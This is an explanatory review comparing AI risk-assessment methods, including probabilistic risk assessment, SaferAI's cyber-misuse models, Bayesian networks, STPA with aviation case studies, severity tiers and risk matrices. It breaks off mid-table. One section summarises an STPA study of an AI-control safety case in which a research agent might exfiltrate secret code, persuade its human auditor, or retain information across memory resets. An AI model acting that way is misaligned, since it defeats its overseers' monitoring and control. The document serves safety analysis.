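On the project's website, under *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, the developers compare PRA with other ways of assessing AI, such as benchmarks and audits, and find it the most balanced. One of their criteria is whether a method accounts for safeguards failing, which benchmarks normally do not. These ratings are the project's own, and the same page lists PRA's weaknesses. Assessors may disagree about probabilities, the examples they receive may anchor their thinking, and they may overlook dangers nobody has foreseen. A thorough assessment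 also takes a lot of expertise, and so much time that the system may change before assessors finish.

If each band spans a factor of ten, a safeguard that halves a risk will usually leave it in the same band. The framework can help a developer find the most serious risks, but it is less useful for judging how much a particular barrier reduces risk.

### The SaferAI method

Murray and colleagues, mostly at SaferAI, wanted finer estimates. Their method has six steps: choose scenarios, divide each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose evidence of AI ability, estimate how that ability changes each factor, and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks.

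The researchers defined each scenario by an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Attackers ranged from amateurs to the best units of leading states. The researchers selected nine of the many possible combinations, including invoice fraud by an amateur, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of electricity networks, and espionage against a weapons manufacturer. They favoured common attacks and removed unrealistic ones. They included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference, so the nine cannot show how AI affects cybercrime in general.

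Each scenario has four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year give the frequency of the initiating event, an attempted attack. Suppose 100 attackers each make 50 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is then $20 million a year.

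Murray and colleagues estimated the probability that the attack would succeed by dividing it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as gaining initial access, moving to other computers in a network, and stealing data. Experts estimated the probability of each step, assuming the attacker had completed the one before it. Murray and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if every included step succeeded, so they multiplied these probabilities, as in an event tree.

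The researchers next set a baseline for attackers without useful help from AI. They drew it from police and government statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. A specialist reviewed each scenario. Data on failed attacks are scarce because attackers do not publish their failures and victims may never notice them.

The researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks as evidence of AI ability and used two. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on it.

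The fifth step was to estimate AI's uplift, meaning the change it makes to each factor. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert imagined that attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. After a joint discussion, they estimated everything again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had 50 sets of estimates to make. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about factors whose baseline probability was already at least 85 per cent, since AI could raise these by a factor of at most 1.18.

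They did not have the resources to repeat this for the other eight scenarios. Instead, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In the last step, they turned every estimate into a probability distribution. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they used a version called PERT, defined by a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its mean is:

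μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If an expert's most likely value is 2 and the range is 1 to 9, the mean is 3, because the long upper tail pulls it up. The researchers then estimated the spread of possible annual losses with a Monte Carlo simulation, the same method of repeated random draws that analysts use with event trees. For each draw, they used the distributions of one randomly chosen expert, which preserves any tendency of that person to estimate everything high or low.

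### What the cyber models produced

With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Fraud by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Losses would be significantly higher still if AI could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. It helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The researchers paired small and large targets to test whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger victims. They saw no clear sign of this for ransomware, but some for attacks on electricity networks.

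They also calculated how much each factor contributed. If AI increased the number of attackers in the earlier example from 100 to 150 and the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, the loss would rise from $20 million to $45 million. Both factors would have grown by 50 per cent, so each would account for half of the increase. No factor contributed the most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker never did in any of them.

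Estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall may be partly an artefact, because the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. For example, if a baseline estimate had a most likely value of 2 and a range of 1 to 9, its mean would be 3. Narrowing the range to between 1 and 3 would reduce the mean to 2, so the estimated risk would fall by a third even though the most likely value had not changed.

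The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the gap in their quantity estimates grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is partly expected, since a probability cannot exceed 1 but a number of attackers has no such limit. The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence. One expert gave a value for a factor that was a third of its baseline, apparently without noticing.

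In the small-company scenario, the language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps compound. If three quantities were each 70 per cent too low, their product would be 97 per cent too low. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's. The other eight scenarios rest on the model's estimates, so they may understate the risk.

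Benchmark results were also only loosely linked to ability. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder ones.

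Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see where they disagree with one another. The study showed that experts disagree mainly about how many people will attack and how much damage they will do, and much less about whether a given step will work. A single overall rating from each expert would not have revealed this.

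The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets past the developer's safeguards. The factor should apply only to the added losses that AI causes, since criminals who are refused help can still attack without AI. In the invented example, AI adds $25 million to a baseline of $20 million. If safeguards prevented 80 per cent of the increase, the loss would fall from $45 million to $25 million, making the safeguards worth $20 million a year. Supporters of the method want estimates like this, which a capability score cannot provide.

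### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, study when a risk stops being tolerable. They find that developers' current thresholds for cyber risk rely heavily on capability tests and rarely on specific threat models. Yet AI can change who attacks as well as how well an attack works. They cite a case, reported by the developer Anthropic, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to steal data from 17 organisations in one month and demand ransoms.

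Jackson and colleagues propose to estimate such risks with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its direct causes can take. Murray and colleagues also used a Bayesian network, mainly to calculate total losses, whereas Jackson and colleagues emphasise using it to combine different kinds of evidence and to update the estimate when new evidence arrives.

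A small invented network shows how this works. A fraudster must persuade an employee to open an email and then persuade a second employee to approve a payment. Both steps depend on whether the AI model can write persuasive personal messages, which analysts consider 50 per cent likely. If it can, each step succeeds with a probability of 0.4. If it can't, each succeeds with a probability of 0.1. The average for each step is 0.25, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0625. But the two steps share a cause, so the correct calculation is:

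P(fraud succeeds) = 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.085

The true risk is over a third higher than the simple product, which is the kind of dependency that worries Paté-Cornell.

Suppose the developer tests the model. A model with the ability passes the test 90 per cent of the time, and a model without it passes 20 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability rises from 50 to 82 per cent, and the probability that a fraud succeeds rises to 0.13. If the model fails, the probability that a fraud succeeds drops to 0.027. A company with a risk threshold of 0.1 would be below it before the test but above it after a pass. The network thus uses a capability score to update the estimate of a risk. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the company should then add safety measures and repeat the estimate until the risk is below the threshold.

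Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. They consider how AI affects the realism and number of messages, the choice of victims and the automation of the attack, and they include AI-based defences. They do not propose a single definitive threshold. A larger network would take a lot of work to fill in, because a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them. The paper from the expert workshop describes both this work and the computing effort as limits on the method.

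### From an agent's failure path to residual risk

An AI agent can cause harm while working for its owner, as well as when criminals misuse it. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace a failure through an agent and score the risk that remains once controls are in place. They divide any system into seven layers: physical equipment, sensors, data, computation, actions, environment and timing. Unlike Pan and colleagues' four levels, the layers in a failure path are listed in order, each with a type of failure such as corruption or delay. In a warehouse robot, for example, a false sensor reading corrupts the data, the computation takes too long, and the robot fails to stop in time and makes an unsafe movement.

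The score for a path is:

R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is the frequency of the threat, Rᵢ is how easily the threat can reach the system, E is how easily it can exploit the system, S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the harm spreads along the way. K measures how effective the controls are. To calculate K, Karim and colleagues model the system as moving at random between six conditions: safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. K is the probability of catastrophe within a set time under the baseline controls, divided by the same probability under the controls being assessed.

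For the robot, K is 1.527 over three-quarters of a second. Once a fault has entered the system, the controls reduce the probability of catastrophe from about 77 to 51 per cent. For an agent that processes loan documents at a bank, K is 1.339, and the probability falls from about 30 to 22 per cent. Karim and colleagues then weakened one control at a time, which gives a direct estimate of how much each one reduces risk. The robot's score rose most when detection or response was weak, and the bank agent's rose most when detection was weak.

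The total scores are less informative. The robot scores about 2.56 million and the bank agent about 0.97 million, but these scores have no unit, and Karim and colleagues say that readers should only compare them with each other. Even that comparison mostly reflects the inputs, because the robot scores about 2.7 times as high and the values that the researchers chose for severity and spread already differ by a factor of 2.6. K also leaves out the starting probability. It is 2 whether controls reduce the probability of catastrophe from 80 to 40 per cent or from 0.08 to 0.04 per cent, so the other factors have to account for the difference.

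A separate penalty for hidden failures grows with the time a system spends in a degraded condition that nobody can observe. The penalty was negligible over three-quarters of a second, even for the bank agent, although such a short period makes little sense for that system. It became the largest part of the score over a 12-hour hospital shift.

### How the schemes divide a failure

Murray and colleagues describe two other schemes that follow AI-related harm step by step. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 real incidents to study how AI helps cyberattackers. They defined a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step. Chin (2025) maps the causal steps from a hazard to a catastrophe and describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as intent and reach, but does not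 give numbers.

| Scheme | Starting point | Stages | End state | What analysts estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA for AI (Wisakanto and colleagues) | An aspect of the AI system | Capability exists, someone misuses it, harm occurs | Harm to people, society or nature | Bands of likelihood and severity |
| SaferAI's cyber models (Murray and colleagues) | An attempted attack | Up to 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact | Economic loss | Distributions of annual loss |
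| Rodriguez and colleagues | A typical attack scenario | Steps of the Cyber Kill Chain, a standard sequence for cyberattacks | A completed attack | Cost that AI saves at the bottlenecks |
| Chin | A hazard such as a dangerous capability | Causal steps specific to each scenario | Catastrophic harm | No numbers |
| Agent failure paths (Karim and colleagues) | A fault entering one layer | Compromised, detected, contained, then recovered or catastrophic | Recovery or catastrophe | A relative score for remaining risk |

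Only Karim and colleagues treat the defender's actions as separate stages. In both cyber schemes, the stages are the attacker's actions, and defences are included only in the probability or cost of each step. The SaferAI model, for example, has no separate number that an analyst could change to find out what a new login check is worth to a company. An expert would first have to estimate how much the check reduces the attacker's chance of gaining access. The model can then calculate how that reduction affects annual losses.

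## The case for analysing control instead of chains of failures

Stage-by-stage estimation assumes that an accident begins when something goes wrong and grows because barriers fail. But Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that in many accidents in software-rich systems, every component does what its designers specified and the harm comes from how the components interact. An analyst who searches such a system for barriers that might fail can miss the danger altogether.

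### Accidents in which every component worked

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents of this kind. The Mars Polar Lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to switch them off as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. These were expected, but nobody had written them into the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

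A barrier can even contribute to an accident by working as designed. Airliners slow down on the runway with thrust reversers, and an interlock stops pilots from using them in the air. When a Tupolev landed very softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the interlock kept the reversers shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up instead and hit a highway embankment.

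Engineers traditionally divide a system into parts, study each part alone and combine the results. Leveson argues that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together and don't affect one another through feedback loops. An analyst must also be able to examine their interactions two at a time. She thinks older electromechanical equipment comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but that systems built around software often don't.

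Her alternative, set out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which represents the current state of the process. The lander's software had a wrong process model, because it registered a landing that had not happened. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft.

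This theory still includes barriers. Leveson and Thomas count interlocks and redundancy as forms of control, along with procedures, regulation and insurance. They regard a chain of failures as a special case of inadequate control.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both involved a program that followed its specification. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the program's safety and published its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

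The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed too high an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on their control wheels. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

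On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. MCAS lowered the nose and the pilots raised it more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor gave an angle of 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right one. The flight data suggest that the crew disconnected the stabiliser's motor, which is part of the standard procedure. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. They appear to have reconnected the motor by about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS then lowered the nose again.

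Boeing had considered an unwanted activation of MCAS at full strength. It classified the hazard as "major", meaning a remote event that could reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload. "Hazardous" and "catastrophic" were the graver classes. The classification was important because it determined how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training would be. It depended on four assumptions:

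- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the same false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude instruments disagreed. The NTSB compared the two accident flights with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, on which a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

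The crashes only partly fit Leveson's theory, because a component did fail. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the first crash in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Its findings included a malfunctioning sensor and poor pilot training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes another contributing factor, that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. A fault tree would have shown this weakness as a minimal cut set with one member.

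An analyst could also have included the crew in an event tree as a barrier with a probability of failure, without asking what the crew would see and hear when the sensor failed. The false reading both activated MCAS and confused the crew who had to stop it, so they were much more likely to fail than a test with an isolated fault would suggest. An analyst who models control has to consider this effect, because the crew's feedback is part of the model.

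### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such dangers in advance. An analyst can apply it to the invented company whose AI agent works on customer records, subject to a permission check and a monitor.

Analysts first list the losses that stakeholders want to prevent. They then list hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. This definition is narrower than Kaplan and Garrick's, which covers any source of danger. A release of radioactive material is a hazard in this sense, but the wind that carries it towards a city is not, because the plant's designers can't control the wind. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming failed components at this point, since doing so narrows the search too early.

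The company wants to prevent the permanent loss of customer records and wrong charges to customers. It identifies two hazards:

- H1: the live database lacks records that the company still needs.
- H2: two linked databases disagree about a customer's account.

Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint. For H2, the constraint is that linked databases must agree about every account.

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. People and systems with more authority are higher in the diagram, with arrows for commands pointing down and arrows for feedback pointing up. The table lists the same information for the company.

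| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets targets and rules for staff | Monthly number of completed tasks |
| Employee on duty | Assigns tasks, restores records, restarts a suspended agent | Alerts and customers' complaints |
| Monitor | Suspends the agent | A log of the agent's actions |
| Permission check | Allows or refuses each action | The action requested and the list of protected systems |
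| Agent | Changes and deletes records | The databases' replies |

A command in the table may still go wrong or be ignored, and feedback may be late or false. Even so, Leveson and Thomas say that drawing the structure is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. In this company, the manager receives no information about suspensions, and the monitor cannot tell whether the agent is halfway through an update.

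In the third step, analysts consider four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The table lists these for the monitor's command to suspend the agent.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The monitor doesn't suspend the agent while it deletes records that the company needs | H1 |
| Given wrongly | The monitor suspends the agent after it has updated an account in one linked database but not the other | H2 |
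| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The monitor suspends the agent only after it has deleted most of the records | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The suspension ends before anyone has cancelled the faulty task | H1 |

The context is essential because designers would not include a command that was always unsafe. Analysts keep an entry even if another safeguard might prevent the harm, because STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas claim that the four types are provably complete. This claim covers only the types, so the analyst still has to think of contexts such as the half-finished update.

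The half-finished update would not appear in the company's event tree, because the tree begins with an unauthorised action and counts a suspension as a success. But the monitor can also suspend the agent during legitimate work. If it did so on one task in 10,000, it would cause 100 wrong suspensions a year, compared with about one justified suspension. Any of the 100 could leave two databases in disagreement, even though the agent was doing its job and the monitor successfully stopped it. The remedy is to require the agent to finish or reverse a linked update before it stops.

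In the fourth step, analysts look for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. In the last row of the table, for example, the suspension ends too soon because the employee restarts the agent. The alert doesn't include a reason for the suspension, about 99 in 100 earlier alerts were false, and the manager counts only completed tasks. The employee reasonably concludes that this is another false alarm. The company should put the reason in the alert and stop rewarding quick restarts, rather than remind the employee to be careful, which would achieve little.

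Analysts also look for scenarios in which a controller gives a safe command that has no effect. For example, the monitor may suspend the agent, but a job the agent started earlier keeps running on another server. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

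The employee's command to restore records leads to another danger that the event tree would miss. Suppose a billing error marks some active accounts as closed, and the agent is assigned to delete closed accounts every night. An employee notices that records are missing, restores them from a backup, confirms they are back and closes the case. But nobody has corrected the billing error, so the agent deletes the records again that night. The permission check allows this because the task is authorised, and the monitor detects nothing unusual. A week later, the last good backup expires and the records can no longer be restored.

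The employee gave the right command too early, before anyone had corrected the billing error. MCAS behaved much like this agent. The false reading had not changed, so MCAS repeated a command that the pilots had just reversed. Analysts can draw an event tree for the sequence once they know of it, but a tree that starts from unauthorised actions would not lead them to it, because the sequence contains none.

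Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is the companion method for accidents that have already happened. Investigators draw the same kind of control structure and work out why the controls did not prevent the loss. For the 737 MAX, they could trace the controls upward from the pilots and MCAS to Boeing, and then to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists studies that used CAST on the 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. Mylius points out that an organisation with an existing STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly by reusing the control structure.

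### STPA applied to frontier AI

Mylius wrote his study because he found that leading AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but don't describe a systematic method. He tested STPA on a safety case that Korbak and colleagues had sketched earlier in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

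The case concerns an AI company that uses a language-model agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The agent writes code, runs experiments, and has access to internal files and the web. The danger is that it will send secret code outside the company. Safeguards include a weaker but trusted model that checks the agent's work, a second copy of the agent that also monitors it, a human auditor, and resets of the agent's memory. Researchers call this approach "AI control", which is narrower than Leveson's sense of "control" and means safeguards that should prevent harm even if the AI is trying to get around them.

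Mylius listed six losses and gave examples from a list of 18 hazards. He concentrated on the loss of intellectual property through an agent that sends data outside. After identifying unsafe commands throughout the system, he chose four that would illustrate different kinds of cause:

- The safety team delays a shutdown after an attempted theft, because the company wants to finish urgent research and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
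- A memory reset leaves some information behind because of a software bug, and nobody verifies that the reset has worked.
- The auditor approves malicious work because the agent has been able to persuade the auditor, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions.
- The agent preserves information across resets through access that it legitimately has, because the designers assumed that it would use this access only for its tasks.

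According to Mylius, the analysis made explicit several factors that the safety case would need to address to provide more assurance. One is whether the company would shut the agent down when its safeguards raised an alarm. In the first scenario, the detection works and the staff know about the attempt, but they continue anyway. The auditor scenario combines a technical cause with a human one, because the agent has a channel to the auditor and the auditor is open to persuasion. Testing the monitor or the auditor separately could miss this combination.

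This is limited evidence that STPA finds more than other methods do. Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not analyse the same system with a rival method. He acknowledges that another systematic approach might have found the same causes. The system was also hypothetical, so he recommends that a company try STPA on a real one, with one or two people and a single threat. To show that the effort can be modest, he cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if Google had done the analysis earlier, it would probably have fixed in time to prevent at least four major incidents.

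Mylius also suggests that language models could do part of the work, since STPA divides it into small, well-defined tasks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes one such tool and applies STPA to the whole class. The controllers include the language model, the software that validates its output, the gate that releases reports, and the on-call engineer. The hazards include a model call missing from the log, a change in the model's governing rules between runs, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The tool might also email a report with unresolved validation errors. In that case, the email system works correctly, but the tool lacks a constraint that no report may leave until someone has resolved its errors.

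### The critics' reply

STPA lists ways control could be inadequate but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Touzet and colleagues classify it as a tool for building scenarios, and argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real decisions about trade-offs. For example, the company's records can disappear because the monitor misses an unauthorised deletion or because the agent repeats an authorised one. Both lead to H1, but the analysis wouldn't show the manager which to fix first.

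Leveson and Thomas allow analysts to rank findings by the losses they could lead to. This ranking distinguishes a lost record from a wrong bill, but not a monthly event from one that happens once a century. STPA also cannot show that a design meets a numerical limit, such as the one in American aviation rules.

Supporters of STPA answer that a numerical estimate can be misleading if it omits important causes. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Mylius adds that data on frontier AI are scarce and that quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events, so expert judgement may be the best available guide.

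This is a good reason to distrust some estimates, but the manager still has to decide what to fix first. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB wanted to keep hazard classifications and improve what went into them. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could set off, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots.

Some engineers have tried to add rankings to STPA. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2023), a report that uses an autonomous work machine as its running example, offers optional extensions to the method and connects it with the risk priority number, the combined score used in FMECA. Such a score could help the company rank its findings, but it could not show that the risk is below a limit, because it is not a frequency.

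A fuller combination would use STPA to find the scenarios and PRA to estimate them. Touzet and colleagues recommend something close to this, since they want analysts to build scenarios in a form that they can later quantify. In the invented company, suppose that billing errors lead to repeated deletions twice a year, and that each day there is a 30 per cent chance that someone notices the records have disappeared again. If the days are independent, the chance that nobody notices for seven days is:

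0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08

The company would then permanently lose records about 0.16 times a year, eight times as often as it suffers serious harm from unauthorised actions. The manager now has a reason to deal with the repeated deletions first.

The 30 per cent figure is hard to defend, however, because the employee has closed the case and has little reason to look again. If the daily chance of noticing were only 5 per cent, the company would lose the records in about 70 per cent of cases, or 1.4 times a year. The estimate therefore depends mostly on what feedback the employee receives after restoring the records. A daily list of deleted accounts would make the loss less likely and help analysts estimate more accurately how often people notice.

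## The case for severity tiers and safety arguments

The estimate of how often the company permanently loses records depended mostly on a guess about whether anyone would notice. Supporters of severity tiers would rather avoid such guesses and start from the outcome. Permanently losing customer records is serious, so they would require the company to keep a backup that the agent cannot reach and that does not expire after a week, however often the records would otherwise be lost.

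This is the third position, in which the severity of the outcome determines the protection. Such a safety goal doesn't need to contain a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

### Severity classes in aviation

Engineers designing an aircraft system list the ways each function could fail and sort the failures into five classes by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully developers must build any software that could cause it. The levels of care for software come from DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European authorities accept.

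| Severity class | Typical effect | Must be rarer than, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew near its limits | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
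| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The objectives cover planning, requirements, code, testing and records. At Level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, engineers must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program lets the thrust reversers open only if the weight switches are on and the wheels are turning. Level A tests must show that changing only the state of the switches changes the result, and that changing only whether the wheels are turning does too.

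Developers of Level A software meet the 71 objectives instead of showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours. No practical amount of testing could show that, and software fails because of design mistakes, not wear.

Assigning the class still requires judgement, and a wrong class can invalidate everything based on it. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS depended on a guess about how pilots would behave, just as the employee's branch in an event tree depends on a guess about staff. The rules also prohibit any design in which a single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, and MCAS relied on one sensor.

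### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in chemical plants, factories and other industrial settings. Engineers assign each protective function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how much it has to reduce a risk. If the function is needed no more than about once a year, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

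The hypothetical company's monitor encounters about one unauthorised action a year. Without the monitor, serious harm would occur once every 5 years. If the company tolerates that harm once every 100 years, the monitor must reduce the risk by a factor of 20, which requires SIL 1. If the harm were more severe and the company tolerated it only once every 10,000 years, the factor would be 2,000 and the monitor would need SIL 3.

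For hardware, engineers then calculate the failure probability from component data. For software, they follow tables of recommended techniques, such as coding rules, reviews and testing methods, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. A SIL therefore combines two of the three positions. A risk estimate determines the level, but for software, prescribed practices replace the estimate of failure probability.

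### Risk matrices and Cox's proof

Many organisations account for likelihood without a full PRA by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has one with five bands on each side. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI regulators adopt the main principle of the ICAO matrix: the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be.

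Joe Rogero assessed risks at ExxonMobil and later co-wrote the PRA for AI framework. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), he explains how the oil industry uses such grids. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published the essay, but the views are Rogero's own. Oil industry assessors round likelihoods to the nearest power of ten and sort injuries into groups such as first aid, hospitalisation and death. Each cell has a colour, and a company might tolerate an orange risk while it schedules repairs but shut down the whole plant over a red risk that it cannot reduce.

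In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the invented company has a likelihood band of 1 to 10 per cent a year, and two bands for losses, one from $100,000 to $1 million and the other from $1 million to $10 million. It compares two risks:

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Loss band |
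|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing fault | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Lower |
| Data leak | 2% | $1.1 million | $22,000 | Higher |

Both risks are in the same likelihood band, so the matrix ranks the leak above the billing fault, even though the expected loss from the billing fault is almost four times as large.

Moving the borders would not solve the problem. Cox began with the modest condition that every risk in the top category (red) should be greater than every risk in the bottom category (green). Suppose a red cell and a green cell meet at the $1 million border. A risk just on the red side with a likelihood of 1 per cent has an expected loss of about $10,000, while a risk just on the green side with a likelihood of 10 per cent has an expected loss of about $100,000. The green risk is greater, so the condition fails, and it would fail at any other border for the same reason. A consistent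 matrix therefore needs a middle category between red and green, and even then it can misrank risks in the middle category against risks in the neighbouring categories.

Cox also shows that if the lowest likelihood band goes down to zero, none of its cells can be red, because each includes risks that are close to zero. This result is more awkward for supporters of tiers, since a rare catastrophe is what they most want to mark red. They can answer that Cox measures risk by expected loss, the formula that Kaplan and Garrick rejected, and that a regulator may well care more about a rare catastrophe than about frequent small accidents with the same expected loss. But this answer doesn't help with the leak and the billing fault, since hardly anyone would fear a loss of $1.1 million that much more than a loss of $900,000.

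Cox also warned that a risk matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the severe risks are the rare ones, which is usually the case. Assessors who rate risks one at a time can miss the total risk. Ten separate dangers that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

### Capability thresholds at AI developers

AI developers have mostly based their tiers on the model's ability instead of the likelihood of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger.

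| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
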